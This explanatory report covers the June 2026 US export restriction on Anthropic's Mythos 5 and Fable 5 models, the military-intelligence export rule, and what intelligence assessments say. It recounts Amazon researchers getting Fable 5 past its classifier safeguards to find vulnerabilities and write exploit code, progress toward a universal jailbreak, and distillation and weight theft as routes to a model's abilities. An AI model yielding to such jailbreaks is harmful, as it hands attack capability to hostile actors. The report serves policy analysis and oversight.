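# The concern that foreign military intelligence services could use frontier AI models

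## Which foreign services are meant, and how could they get hold of an AI model?

US officials fear that the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other states could use the most capable American AI models to break into computer networks, sort through what they collect and choose targets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited that risk in June 2026 when he ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend exports of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic, which pressed the government to restore access, has a stake in the dispute and is also a main source of public evidence on how foreign hackers use AI.

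### Models, weights and remote access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model loses this label when newer ones overtake it, even though its abilities haven't changed.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture (the design that determines how the numbers combine) together make up the whole working model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines without outside monitoring. Models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download are called open-weight models.

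Anthropic sells remote access to its best models but keeps their weights. A customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on computers the developer controls, and the customer receives only the answer, not the weights, architecture or source code. This gives the developer some power over who uses the model and for what, because it can record requests, refuse some and close accounts. Remote access also makes the legal position awkward, because US export rules were developed around things that leave the country.

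### The military services

Russia's military intelligence service is the GRU, and its hackers have left a long public record. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) of the service, which accompanied new sanctions, describes three units:

- Unit 26165 gathers intelligence and sometimes leaks what it steals. To follow foreign aid on its way to Ukraine, it broke into private cameras near ports, railway stations, border crossings and military sites in Ukraine, Moldova and 11 NATO countries.
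- Unit 74455 specialises in destruction. In 2015 it cut power to 230,000 people in Ukraine for between one and six hours.
- Unit 29155, better known for sabotage and for the attempted murder of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England, has a newer cyber wing that the British consider ill-disciplined. It planted data-wiping software on more than 70 Ukrainian government systems before the 2022 invasion.

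China's military intelligence work is harder to attribute to a single body. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has an Intelligence Bureau within its Joint Staff Department, but other parts of the PLA do much of its interception and hacking. Until 2024 the Strategic Support Force did that work, having absorbed the old department for espionage and technical reconnaissance in cyberspace and a bureau for reconnaissance from space, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025). On April 19, 2024, the PLA split the force into the Cyberspace Force, the Information Support Force and the Aerospace Force, which all answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the Chinese military's top body.

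The PLA's Cyberspace Force matters most here. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025) reconstructs its structure from thousands of recruitment notices, along with procurement documents, academic research and news coverage. It identifies five regional "technical reconnaissance bases", roughly one for each of the PLA's military theatres, which collect and analyse intelligence for the commanders there. A Cyberspace Operations Base handles offensive hacking, electronic warfare and psychological warfare. Its research units look for software vulnerabilities and work on breaking encryption, and a capable model might help with both. Costello infers all this from indirect evidence about a secretive organisation, and he hedges many of the details.

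A model could also reach Chinese intelligence officers through the Information Support Force, which does no spying. T2COM G2 (2025), a US Army intelligence office, describes it as the arm that runs the PLA's information networks and brings AI into its operations.

Iran has two armed forces, the regular military (the Artesh) and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The IRGC has an Intelligence Organization, which Tenable's *Operation Epic Fury* describes as focused on surveillance and counterintelligence, and a separate Cyber-Electronic Command for cyberwarfare. The command has used supposed activists as cover. In late 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 Israeli-made industrial devices, including 34 in the US wastewater sector. The US Treasury then sanctioned six of the command's officials for directing the operation, according to CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism*.

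In North Korea the equivalent is the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency according to Grey Dynamics' *North Korean Intel Reorg*. State media used a new name for it in September 2025, roughly the General Reconnaissance Information Bureau, and South Korea's unification ministry presumes the bureau has expanded, as The Korea Times reported in *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). Daily NK, which relies on sources inside the country, says the new bureau combines satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence, though outsiders have little means of checking this.

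### Why civilian services confuse the picture

China's Ministry of State Security, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) and Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security are civilian agencies. Like the military services, they hack foreign governments and companies, and outsiders who discover an intrusion can often attribute it only to a state, not to a particular agency. In April 2026 six US agencies warned that hackers they described as Iranian-affiliated were disrupting industrial controllers at American water and energy facilities. The agencies pointed to earlier IRGC activity, but SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* cautions against attributing every such case to the same operator.

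The same report from SentinelOne, a security company, mentions a data-wiping script, probably written with AI help, from a group called Handala. Handala is a front linked to Iran's civilian intelligence ministry, so the script is not evidence that Iranian military hackers use AI. Much of the public evidence on AI and foreign espionage is similarly easy to attribute to the wrong service. A report that "Chinese state hackers" used a model is evidence about the Chinese state, but it bears on the PLA only if something else ties the hackers to the PLA.

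### What the export rule covers

US law distinguishes between military and civilian intelligence services. In January 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, added special restrictions on military intelligence to its regulations. The restrictions implement a 2018 statute that, according to BIS's summary, lists Americans' dealings with foreign military intelligence services alongside their dealings with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The main provision is section 744.22 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which Lutnick relied on in his letter to Anthropic.

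The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* prohibits anyone without a licence from exporting any item subject to US export rules if they know it is meant, even in part, for a "military-intelligence end use" or a "military-intelligence end user" in the listed countries. The bureau can also tell a company directly that a particular export needs a licence because the risk of diversion is too high. It reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

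The end user is "any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services" (which include a coast guard) or of a national guard.

The end use covers only developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing certain military items, or building something into them, in support of such an end user. The items are those on the US Munitions List, the government's catalogue of defence articles, and those under the military entries on Commerce's own control list.

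The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two standing groups of countries that bring in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. For each it gives at least one organisation:

| Country | Military-intelligence end users named in section 744.22 |
|---|---|
| Belarus | Main Intelligence Directorate of the General Staff |
| Burma | Office of Chief of Military Security Affairs; Directorate of Signal |
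| Cambodia | General Department of Research and Intelligence |
| China | Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department |
| Cuba | Directorate of Military Intelligence; Directorate of Military Counterintelligence |
| Iran | IRGC Intelligence Organization; Artesh Directorate for Intelligence |
| North Korea | Reconnaissance General Bureau |
| Russia | GRU |
| Syria | Military Intelligence Service |
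| Venezuela | General Directorate of Military Counterintelligence |

The names listed for these ten countries are examples, and other bodies that fit the definition also count. For example, the table does not list China's Cyberspace Force, but the force's technical reconnaissance bases look like reconnaissance organisations of the armed services on any ordinary reading. The Cyberspace Operations Base is less certain, because attack is a large part of its job. The same doubt applies to Iran's Cyber-Electronic Command.

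The list names no services from any other country, and the rule does not cover unlisted services from those countries. It would not apply to a military intelligence service in Pakistan, for example.

A country can remain on the list after the policy that put it there ends. The United States rescinded Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism on August 24, 2026, but Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* notes that Syria's Military Intelligence Service remained a listed end user pending further changes to the regulations. Cambodia likewise remained under section 744.22 after coming off a separate arms-embargo list, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

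The largest omission from the definitions is civilian services. The rule refers exporters to a neighbouring section, 744.21, for those services. That section is looser for China, where it covers only items on a set list, according to *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). So an item that an exporter may not knowingly supply to the PLA's Intelligence Bureau without a licence might need no licence under either section if it goes to the Ministry of State Security. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed new limits on Americans' support for "intelligence end users", a broader category.

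The rule on military-intelligence end users also leaves a gap for outside helpers. Under section 744.21, people and firms that support military end uses are themselves end users, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Military End User Export Control Rules*. The definition in section 744.22 has no such clause, so a private hacking contractor or a university laboratory is not obviously a military-intelligence end user. A sale to one breaks the rule only if the seller knows that the item is for the service behind it.

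The rule's tie to military hardware also fits AI badly, because an officer who uses a model to summarise stolen emails is not clearly developing or repairing a weapon. This matters little when the seller knows who the officer works for, since the end-user half of the rule covers any item for any purpose. It matters more when the seller knows what a customer is doing but not who the customer is, as is usual for companies that sell access over the internet.

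### Five routes to a capability

A service that wants what a frontier model can do has five broad ways to get it.

1. Disguised accounts. The service, or a company acting for it, buys remote access under a false name or from a false location.
2. Distillation. Someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy acquires some of the original's abilities without its weights. Anthropic has often accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of doing this, as the Harvard Law Review notes.
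3. Theft of weights. A hacker or an insider copies the files that hold the weights, and the thief then has the complete model, which the developer cannot switch off.
4. Open-weight models. The service downloads a model that its developer has published, and runs it in private.
5. Building their own. A state's companies and military institutes train models themselves. The PLA already owns an institute in Wuxi that designs the Sunway chips used in one of China's best-known supercomputers, Costello writes.

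In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China accused China of extracting American AI capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud" (Pearson, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*, 2026). That accusation was against China as a whole, but Republican committee chairmen have also asked the Department of War to list one company, DeepSeek, as a Chinese military company (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The request reflects the chairmen's suspicions and does not establish whether any PLA unit uses DeepSeek's models.

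Limits on remote access can hinder disguised accounts and distillation, since both rely on sending queries to a model on the developer's computers. They do not affect a service's use of a model it has already downloaded, stolen or trained.

### Four kinds of evidence

People who argue about this threat draw on four kinds of evidence, often without saying which. One kind is laboratory tests, which can show that a model is able to do a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, regardless of who has the model.

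Other evidence shows that a service has sought a model. Procurement notices like those Costello collected can show that a unit wanted a tool, but not that the tool arrived or that anyone found it useful.

Evidence that a service has used an AI model usually comes from a developer's records or from code that investigators recover after an attack. The Handala script is evidence of this kind, but the analysts call AI assistance likely rather than certain, and the sponsor is civilian, not military. SentinelOne concludes that AI has made Iranian operators more efficient at work they already did, such as coding, translation and writing lures, but has not given them a new kind of mission.

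Evidence that the use changed the result of an operation is the hardest to find. The UK government makes such a claim about the GRU, though the case does not involve AI. Citing open-source reporting, it says that Unit 26165's malware located Ukrainian military hardware in the Donbas between 2014 and 2016, which enabled Russian artillery to fire on it. It also says that the unit carried out reconnaissance on the shelter in Mariupol's theatre on March 15, 2022, the day before Russian forces struck the building. The timing is suggestive, but the government's account gives no direct evidence that the unit's findings guided the strike. Showing that AI changed a result would be even harder, because one would also have to know how the operation would have gone without the model.

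SentinelOne assesses claims about hacked industrial systems in a similar way, using six steps that run from proving that the target is real to proving physical harm. In June 2026, Handala claimed that it could have interrupted a California water utility's supply. The material it published supported a claim of access to billing data and to a positioning system that field crews use, but not to any system that controls water.

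A service that used a frontier model well would try to leave no public trace, so a sparse public record is weak evidence that nothing has happened. For the same reason, SentinelOne treats the known incidents inside Iran as a minimum, but it adds that the possibility of hidden cases does not justify filling the record with rumour.

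## Why did the US government restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026?

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to them. He cited the risk from foreign military intelligence, but officials had begun to act because Amazon warned that its researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The government has published very little of its reasoning, so it is hard to say how the warning relates to that risk.

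### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Since April, Anthropic had given a limited group of companies an earlier version, Mythos Preview, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. By early June, about 200 firms had access through this programme, Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

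On June 9 Anthropic offered those partners Mythos 5 and released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic explained in its launch post that Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked the hacking safeguards. Dawn reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

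Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with senior officials on June 11. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) or withdraw Fable 5, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

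Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this wording from a copy Bloomberg saw. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

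On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a letter lifting the restriction on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The annex listed more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The State of AI, which cites Reuters. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if the government was worried about who might be using the models, since Commerce could vet named organisations but not the general public.

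On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. He kept the right to reimpose the requirement. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Anthropic's posts of June 12 and June 30 confirm the dates of the release, the order, the exemption and the withdrawal.

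### The legal tools

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for the exports described in it. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment normally required for a new regulation. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions have often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

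An is-informed letter is not formally a ban, and Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for licences. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says applications go through Commerce's ordinary online portal. The option to apply was of little practical use to a company with hundreds of millions of users, particularly given the presumption of denial under the military-intelligence rule.

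The letter rested on two provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- 15 CFR 744.22(b) is the part of the military-intelligence rule that lets BIS require a licence because of the risk of diversion.

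Lutnick also relied on the idea of a deemed export. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a French engineer in San Francisco reads controlled source code, the law treats the code as exported to France. Foreign persons include companies incorporated abroad, but not American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

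The Biden administration had exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the likely effect on business in the United States, Chris McGuire told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*. McGuire worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House.

### A list of countries and a worldwide order

The most obvious objection is that the military-intelligence rule covers only certain countries, while Lutnick's letter covered users in Ottawa as well as Beijing. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use this rule for a licence requirement that applies to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

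Commerce could reply that the provision is about diversion, where an item goes to one customer and ends up with another. A Chinese intelligence service would more likely use a front company or a false location in a third country than open an account in its own name from Beijing, and Anthropic bars access from China anyway. If nobody can tell which foreign accounts are fronts, an order limited to the listed countries would stop very little. Anthropic's admission that it could not reliably verify nationality supports this argument.

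The same reasoning would support a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service a spy might find useful. Mayer Brown describes the provision as letting BIS require licences for "specific" exports, and it is hard to call all foreign use of a mass-market product specific. The order also would not have covered every front company, because a shell company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person.

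The emerging-technology provision fits a worldwide order better because it covers a kind of technology rather than a set of customers. But four members of Congress pointed out that the statute requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, on what authority.

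Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review. He said none was required because is-informed letters, unlike licence decisions, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony explains how BIS normally handles such letters, but not why the separate process for emerging technologies did not apply.

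### Is remote access an export?

The second, more fundamental objection is that a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the model. Tech Policy Press therefore describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

BIS itself had taken this view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

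The deemed-export rule doesn't easily close the gap, because it requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology.

Its essay predicts Commerce will answer that access counts as release because it makes distillation possible. But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers a release when the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code one.

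Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives a better argument for Commerce, based on the model's answers instead of the model itself. US rules define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of a controlled item, and he counts software for conducting cyberattacks among such items. If a model gives a foreign user the information needed to build that software, the answer is arguably controlled technology, and the user has plainly received it. Nobody can know in advance which answers will contain such information, so if Anthropic's filters can't be trusted to stop them, Commerce can say it had to control access to the whole model as a precaution.

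This argument avoids the problem of release, but Lutnick's letter fits it poorly. He restricted the models rather than particular outputs, and he did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone build. The argument also depends on how well the filters work, which is disputed. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay finds it novel and uncertain.

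Access to the weights is simpler. Both sources consider the weights to be technology in the ordinary sense, so giving them to a foreign employee is probably a release. The order was therefore easier to defend for the few foreigners at Anthropic who could handle the weights than for the huge number of people who only typed questions. Even for weights, however, Commerce had a weaker legal basis than before, because the Trump administration had dropped the Biden administration's specific control on them in May 2025.

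The government might have avoided the export question by relying on section 744.6 of the regulations, which, according to a BIS overview, prohibits Americans from supporting certain military-intelligence end users whether or not an item crosses a border. Knowingly running a model for the GRU seems to count as support on any ordinary reading. But Lutnick based his letter on other provisions, and a ban on helping particular intelligence services would not obviously justify cutting off the rest of the world.

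### What officials knew

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Everyone seems to accept this, but they disagree about how serious it was.

Anthropic responded on the night of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then, three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, and all eight models it tried on the exploit had produced the same demonstration.

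Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, was one of the models that managed both. If the result is right, a Chinese model could already provide everything that Amazon's finding gave a Chinese intelligence officer. However, the tests are Anthropic's own, and the company, which had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, had a great deal of money at stake.

Those tests measured only what had come through one gap in the safeguards, while officials may have been more worried about what else could come through. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached. On this view, even a trivial result matters because it shows that the safeguards between the public and a very capable model can fail.

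Anthropic answered that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. That was accurate, but Anthropic had also disclosed in its launch post that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. The company expected someone to succeed eventually, and relied on monitoring to catch them.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies two ways of judging risk behind this disagreement. A government can consider whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, as Anthropic did in its argument, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even if other tools have it too. Hoefer thinks the second approach could extend to nearly every frontier model, but he takes it seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The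 export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive for a similar reason: officials can stop the export first and judge the technical merits afterwards.

Albergotti (2026) gave a different explanation in Semafor the day after the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The story relies on one unnamed source and says it is unclear which group this was, how it gained access and how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company about the jailbreak and the export controls.

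If the report is true, it is the most direct link between the order and a foreign adversary. But it wouldn't show that military intelligence was involved, since "China-linked" could describe a criminal gang, a company or a civilian agency. The report also doesn't specify whether the group used Mythos 5 or the preview version that Anthropic's partners had held since April. If the group used the preview, that would suggest a leak among those partners and would have little to do with Fable 5's safeguards.

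An administration official also said on June 12 that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). This is a reason to delay a powerful hacking tool for everyone, regardless of who the likely attacker is.

In July, Kessler gave the fullest on-the-record account, though it was short. Asked whether Jassy had prompted the order, he declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work is done elsewhere in the department and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates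 AI models.

His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June 30 post, which says CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts could both be right if CAISI rated the safeguards highly but still considered the underlying model too dangerous for anyone to rely on them. Outsiders can't check this because officials have not released the evaluation Kessler described.

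None of these accounts names a military intelligence service that used or sought either model, though a government might reasonably keep such intelligence secret. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis. But the public explanations are mostly about the jailbreak, and foreign military intelligence appears mainly in the legal citation. Lutnick may have chosen section 744.22 because he had evidence about such a service, or because it let him act quickly on a broader fear of hacking.

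### What the letter left open

In his June 12 letter, Lutnick cited the risk of military-intelligence use in the language of the regulation but gave no facts to support it. He did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, or why he had singled out Anthropic. The letter is therefore consistent with both Reuters' report that he acted because officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and Bloomberg's report that he gave no basis for the restrictions.

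Security professionals were among the first to object. On June 14 executives and experts from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than a hundred. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Many of the signatories know the subject well, but some worked for Anthropic's customers.

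The four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with 12 questions and asked for a response by June 26. They wanted the factual basis and technical evaluations behind the finding of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard. They also asked when officials first warned Anthropic, what would get the restriction lifted, and whether other developers had received similar letters.

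It is unclear whether Commerce replied to them in writing. It later answered a few of the questions in passing. The June 30 letter shows what was enough to end the restriction, and Kessler's testimony identifies who assessed the risk. The only public answer to the question about the factual basis is his reference to the government's own evaluation.

A court might have forced the government to explain the order more fully. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had employees in Canada and said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo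 Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which another statute shields from some government controls.

The judge does not appear to have ruled on the case. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, which gave the company most of what it wanted from the judge but left Commerce's claim to control remote access untested. S&P Global reported that at the July hearing, Kessler indicated BIS could restrict models from other developers that ignored the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release.

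## What do intelligence agencies say about the threat?

US intelligence agencies publicly describe China as a strong AI power in its own right, but say very little about foreign intelligence services using American models, the danger Lutnick cited in June 2026. Their public assessments can't show whether he had good evidence, because the agencies keep their sources secret and published the latest annual assessment three months before he acted.

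### How to read a threat assessment

Congress requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to publish a threat assessment every year. ODNI's National Intelligence Council prepares the text with all the agencies, so they have to agree on the wording. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the coming year and uses information available up to March 14. The public version includes the agencies' conclusions but not the intercepts, informants or satellite images behind them. The council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

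Analysts do tell readers how likely they think a claim is. Their rulebook, Intelligence Community Directive 203, ties the usual terms to ranges:

| Term | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% |

ODNI's assessment doesn't include this scale, so readers unfamiliar with it may think "probably" is just a polite way of stating a fact.

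Analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgment as low, moderate or high, based on how good the evidence and reasoning are. High confidence usually means good information from several sources, moderate confidence means credible but poorly corroborated information, and low confidence means scant or questionable information. An analyst can therefore judge an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgment because the evidence is thin. Under the directive, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

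Public summaries of intelligence judgments often leave out the confidence level. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one. Two months later ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) repeated that conclusion but omitted "low confidence", so someone who read only ODNI's version would not know that the CIA thought its evidence was weak.

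According to the same 2025 assessment, the PLA "probably plans to use large language models" for deception, fake news, imitating personas and enabling "attack networks".

- "Probably" puts the chance at 55 to 80 percent, so analysts should expect to be wrong about at least one such judgement in five.
- "Plans" is about intention. The PLA could plan all this and never do it, or try it and find the models disappointing.
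- "The PLA" could mean any part of China's armed forces, from a propaganda unit to the technical reconnaissance bases.
- "Large language models" leaves open who made them, although the sentences just before are about Chinese developers.
- "Attack networks" is unclear. It might mean hacking, or it might mean networks of fake accounts.

ODNI gives no confidence level for any of these claims. A headline writer could easily shorten the sentence to "China's military uses AI to attack networks", which would remove the uncertainty and present a plan as something already happening.

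### What changed between 2025 and 2026

ODNI organised its 2025 assessment mostly by country and its 2026 assessment mostly by type of threat, with a short section on AI. The statements about each country's AI changed a good deal:

| Country | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Almost certainly has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030; PLA probably plans to use language models; fielding AI to improve covert influence and avoid detection | Most capable competitor in AI; aims to lead the world by 2030; adopting AI at scale at home and abroad |
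| Russia | Deploying early AI applications on and off the battlefield, including deepfakes and anti-drone equipment | Nothing specific to Russia |
| Iran | Nothing specific to Iran | Nothing specific to Iran |
| North Korea | Nothing specific to North Korea | Nothing specific to North Korea |

The new layout may explain much of this. Russian deepfakes fit more naturally in a chapter on Russia than in a page or so on AI in general. Politics may also have played a part. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that AI-made disinformation, a prominent subject in 2024, was almost absent from the 2026 report and the hearing on it. In the meantime, the Trump administration had been dismantling government work against misinformation. A year before the 2026 report, ODNI expected that using AI in the war would probably sharpen Russian tactics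 for any later conflict with NATO, so the missing passage on Russia does not imply a judgement that the Russian military had lost interest in AI.

The discussion of military AI in ODNI's 2026 assessment is mostly about the technology rather than who has it. ODNI says AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, but doesn't say who used it. It expects AI, combined with drones and commercial satellite images, to put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries. It also says AI lets intelligence analysts make sense of immense datasets quickly. That ability would be as useful to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, as to the CIA.

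The assessment's pages on hacking don't mention AI. They call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks and describe Russia's hackers as advanced, Iran's as still determined despite recent setbacks, and North Korea's as sophisticated and agile.

When she presented the assessment to the Senate, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard testified that AI "will likely accelerate these threats in the cyber domain" and would help both attackers and defenders (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Her one example was an extortion campaign in August 2025, in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool against governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions.

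Defense One called that campaign "China-run", but Gabbard named no country in her published statement. Her list of victims closely matches those in a case Anthropic had made public that same month, in which a criminal used Claude to steal data and demand ransoms. If it is the same case, her only example to the Senate involved an American model, but the user was a criminal, not a foreign intelligence officer.

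Outside reviewers liked the 2026 assessment's treatment of hacking in general. The National Interest (2026) gave it a strong grade but criticized it for hedging on specific operations under way. Readers interested in this threat would most want to know about those operations, but agencies have good reason to keep them secret, since naming one would alert the hackers that they are being watched.

### The Pentagon on China

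The Defense Department's yearly report to Congress on China's military goes into more detail about what the PLA might do with language models. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the main passages from the December 2025 edition. The Pentagon lists three uses: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring fake content for influence campaigns. It also reports that China was investing in AI to collect and analyse intelligence, the use closest to Lutnick's stated worry.

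According to the Pentagon, Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with leading American models in 2024, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can draw on their work through "military-civil fusion", a set of policies that make civilian research available to the armed forces. Officials wrote that this gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs". That statement is not a finding that any particular unit has done so.

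The previous year's report was more concrete, citing complaints by PLA researchers that the military lacked people with enough foreign-language skill and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda. Generative AI offered a way around this shortage. This use of AI is modest but believable, because it addresses a problem the PLA's own researchers had described.

The PLA's published goals for 2027 also include speeding up what it calls "intelligentization", or building AI into weapons, command and planning, alongside older programmes of mechanisation and computerisation. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) adds that China conceals much of what these goals require. That makes it hard to say how far the PLA has progressed, or even what would count as success.

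The report's biggest weakness here is its age. It covers 2024, and Anthropic gave its first partners Mythos Preview in April 2026. We can't infer from any Pentagon judgement about Chinese models in 2024 whether the PLA wanted Mythos or how much difference the model would have made to the PLA.

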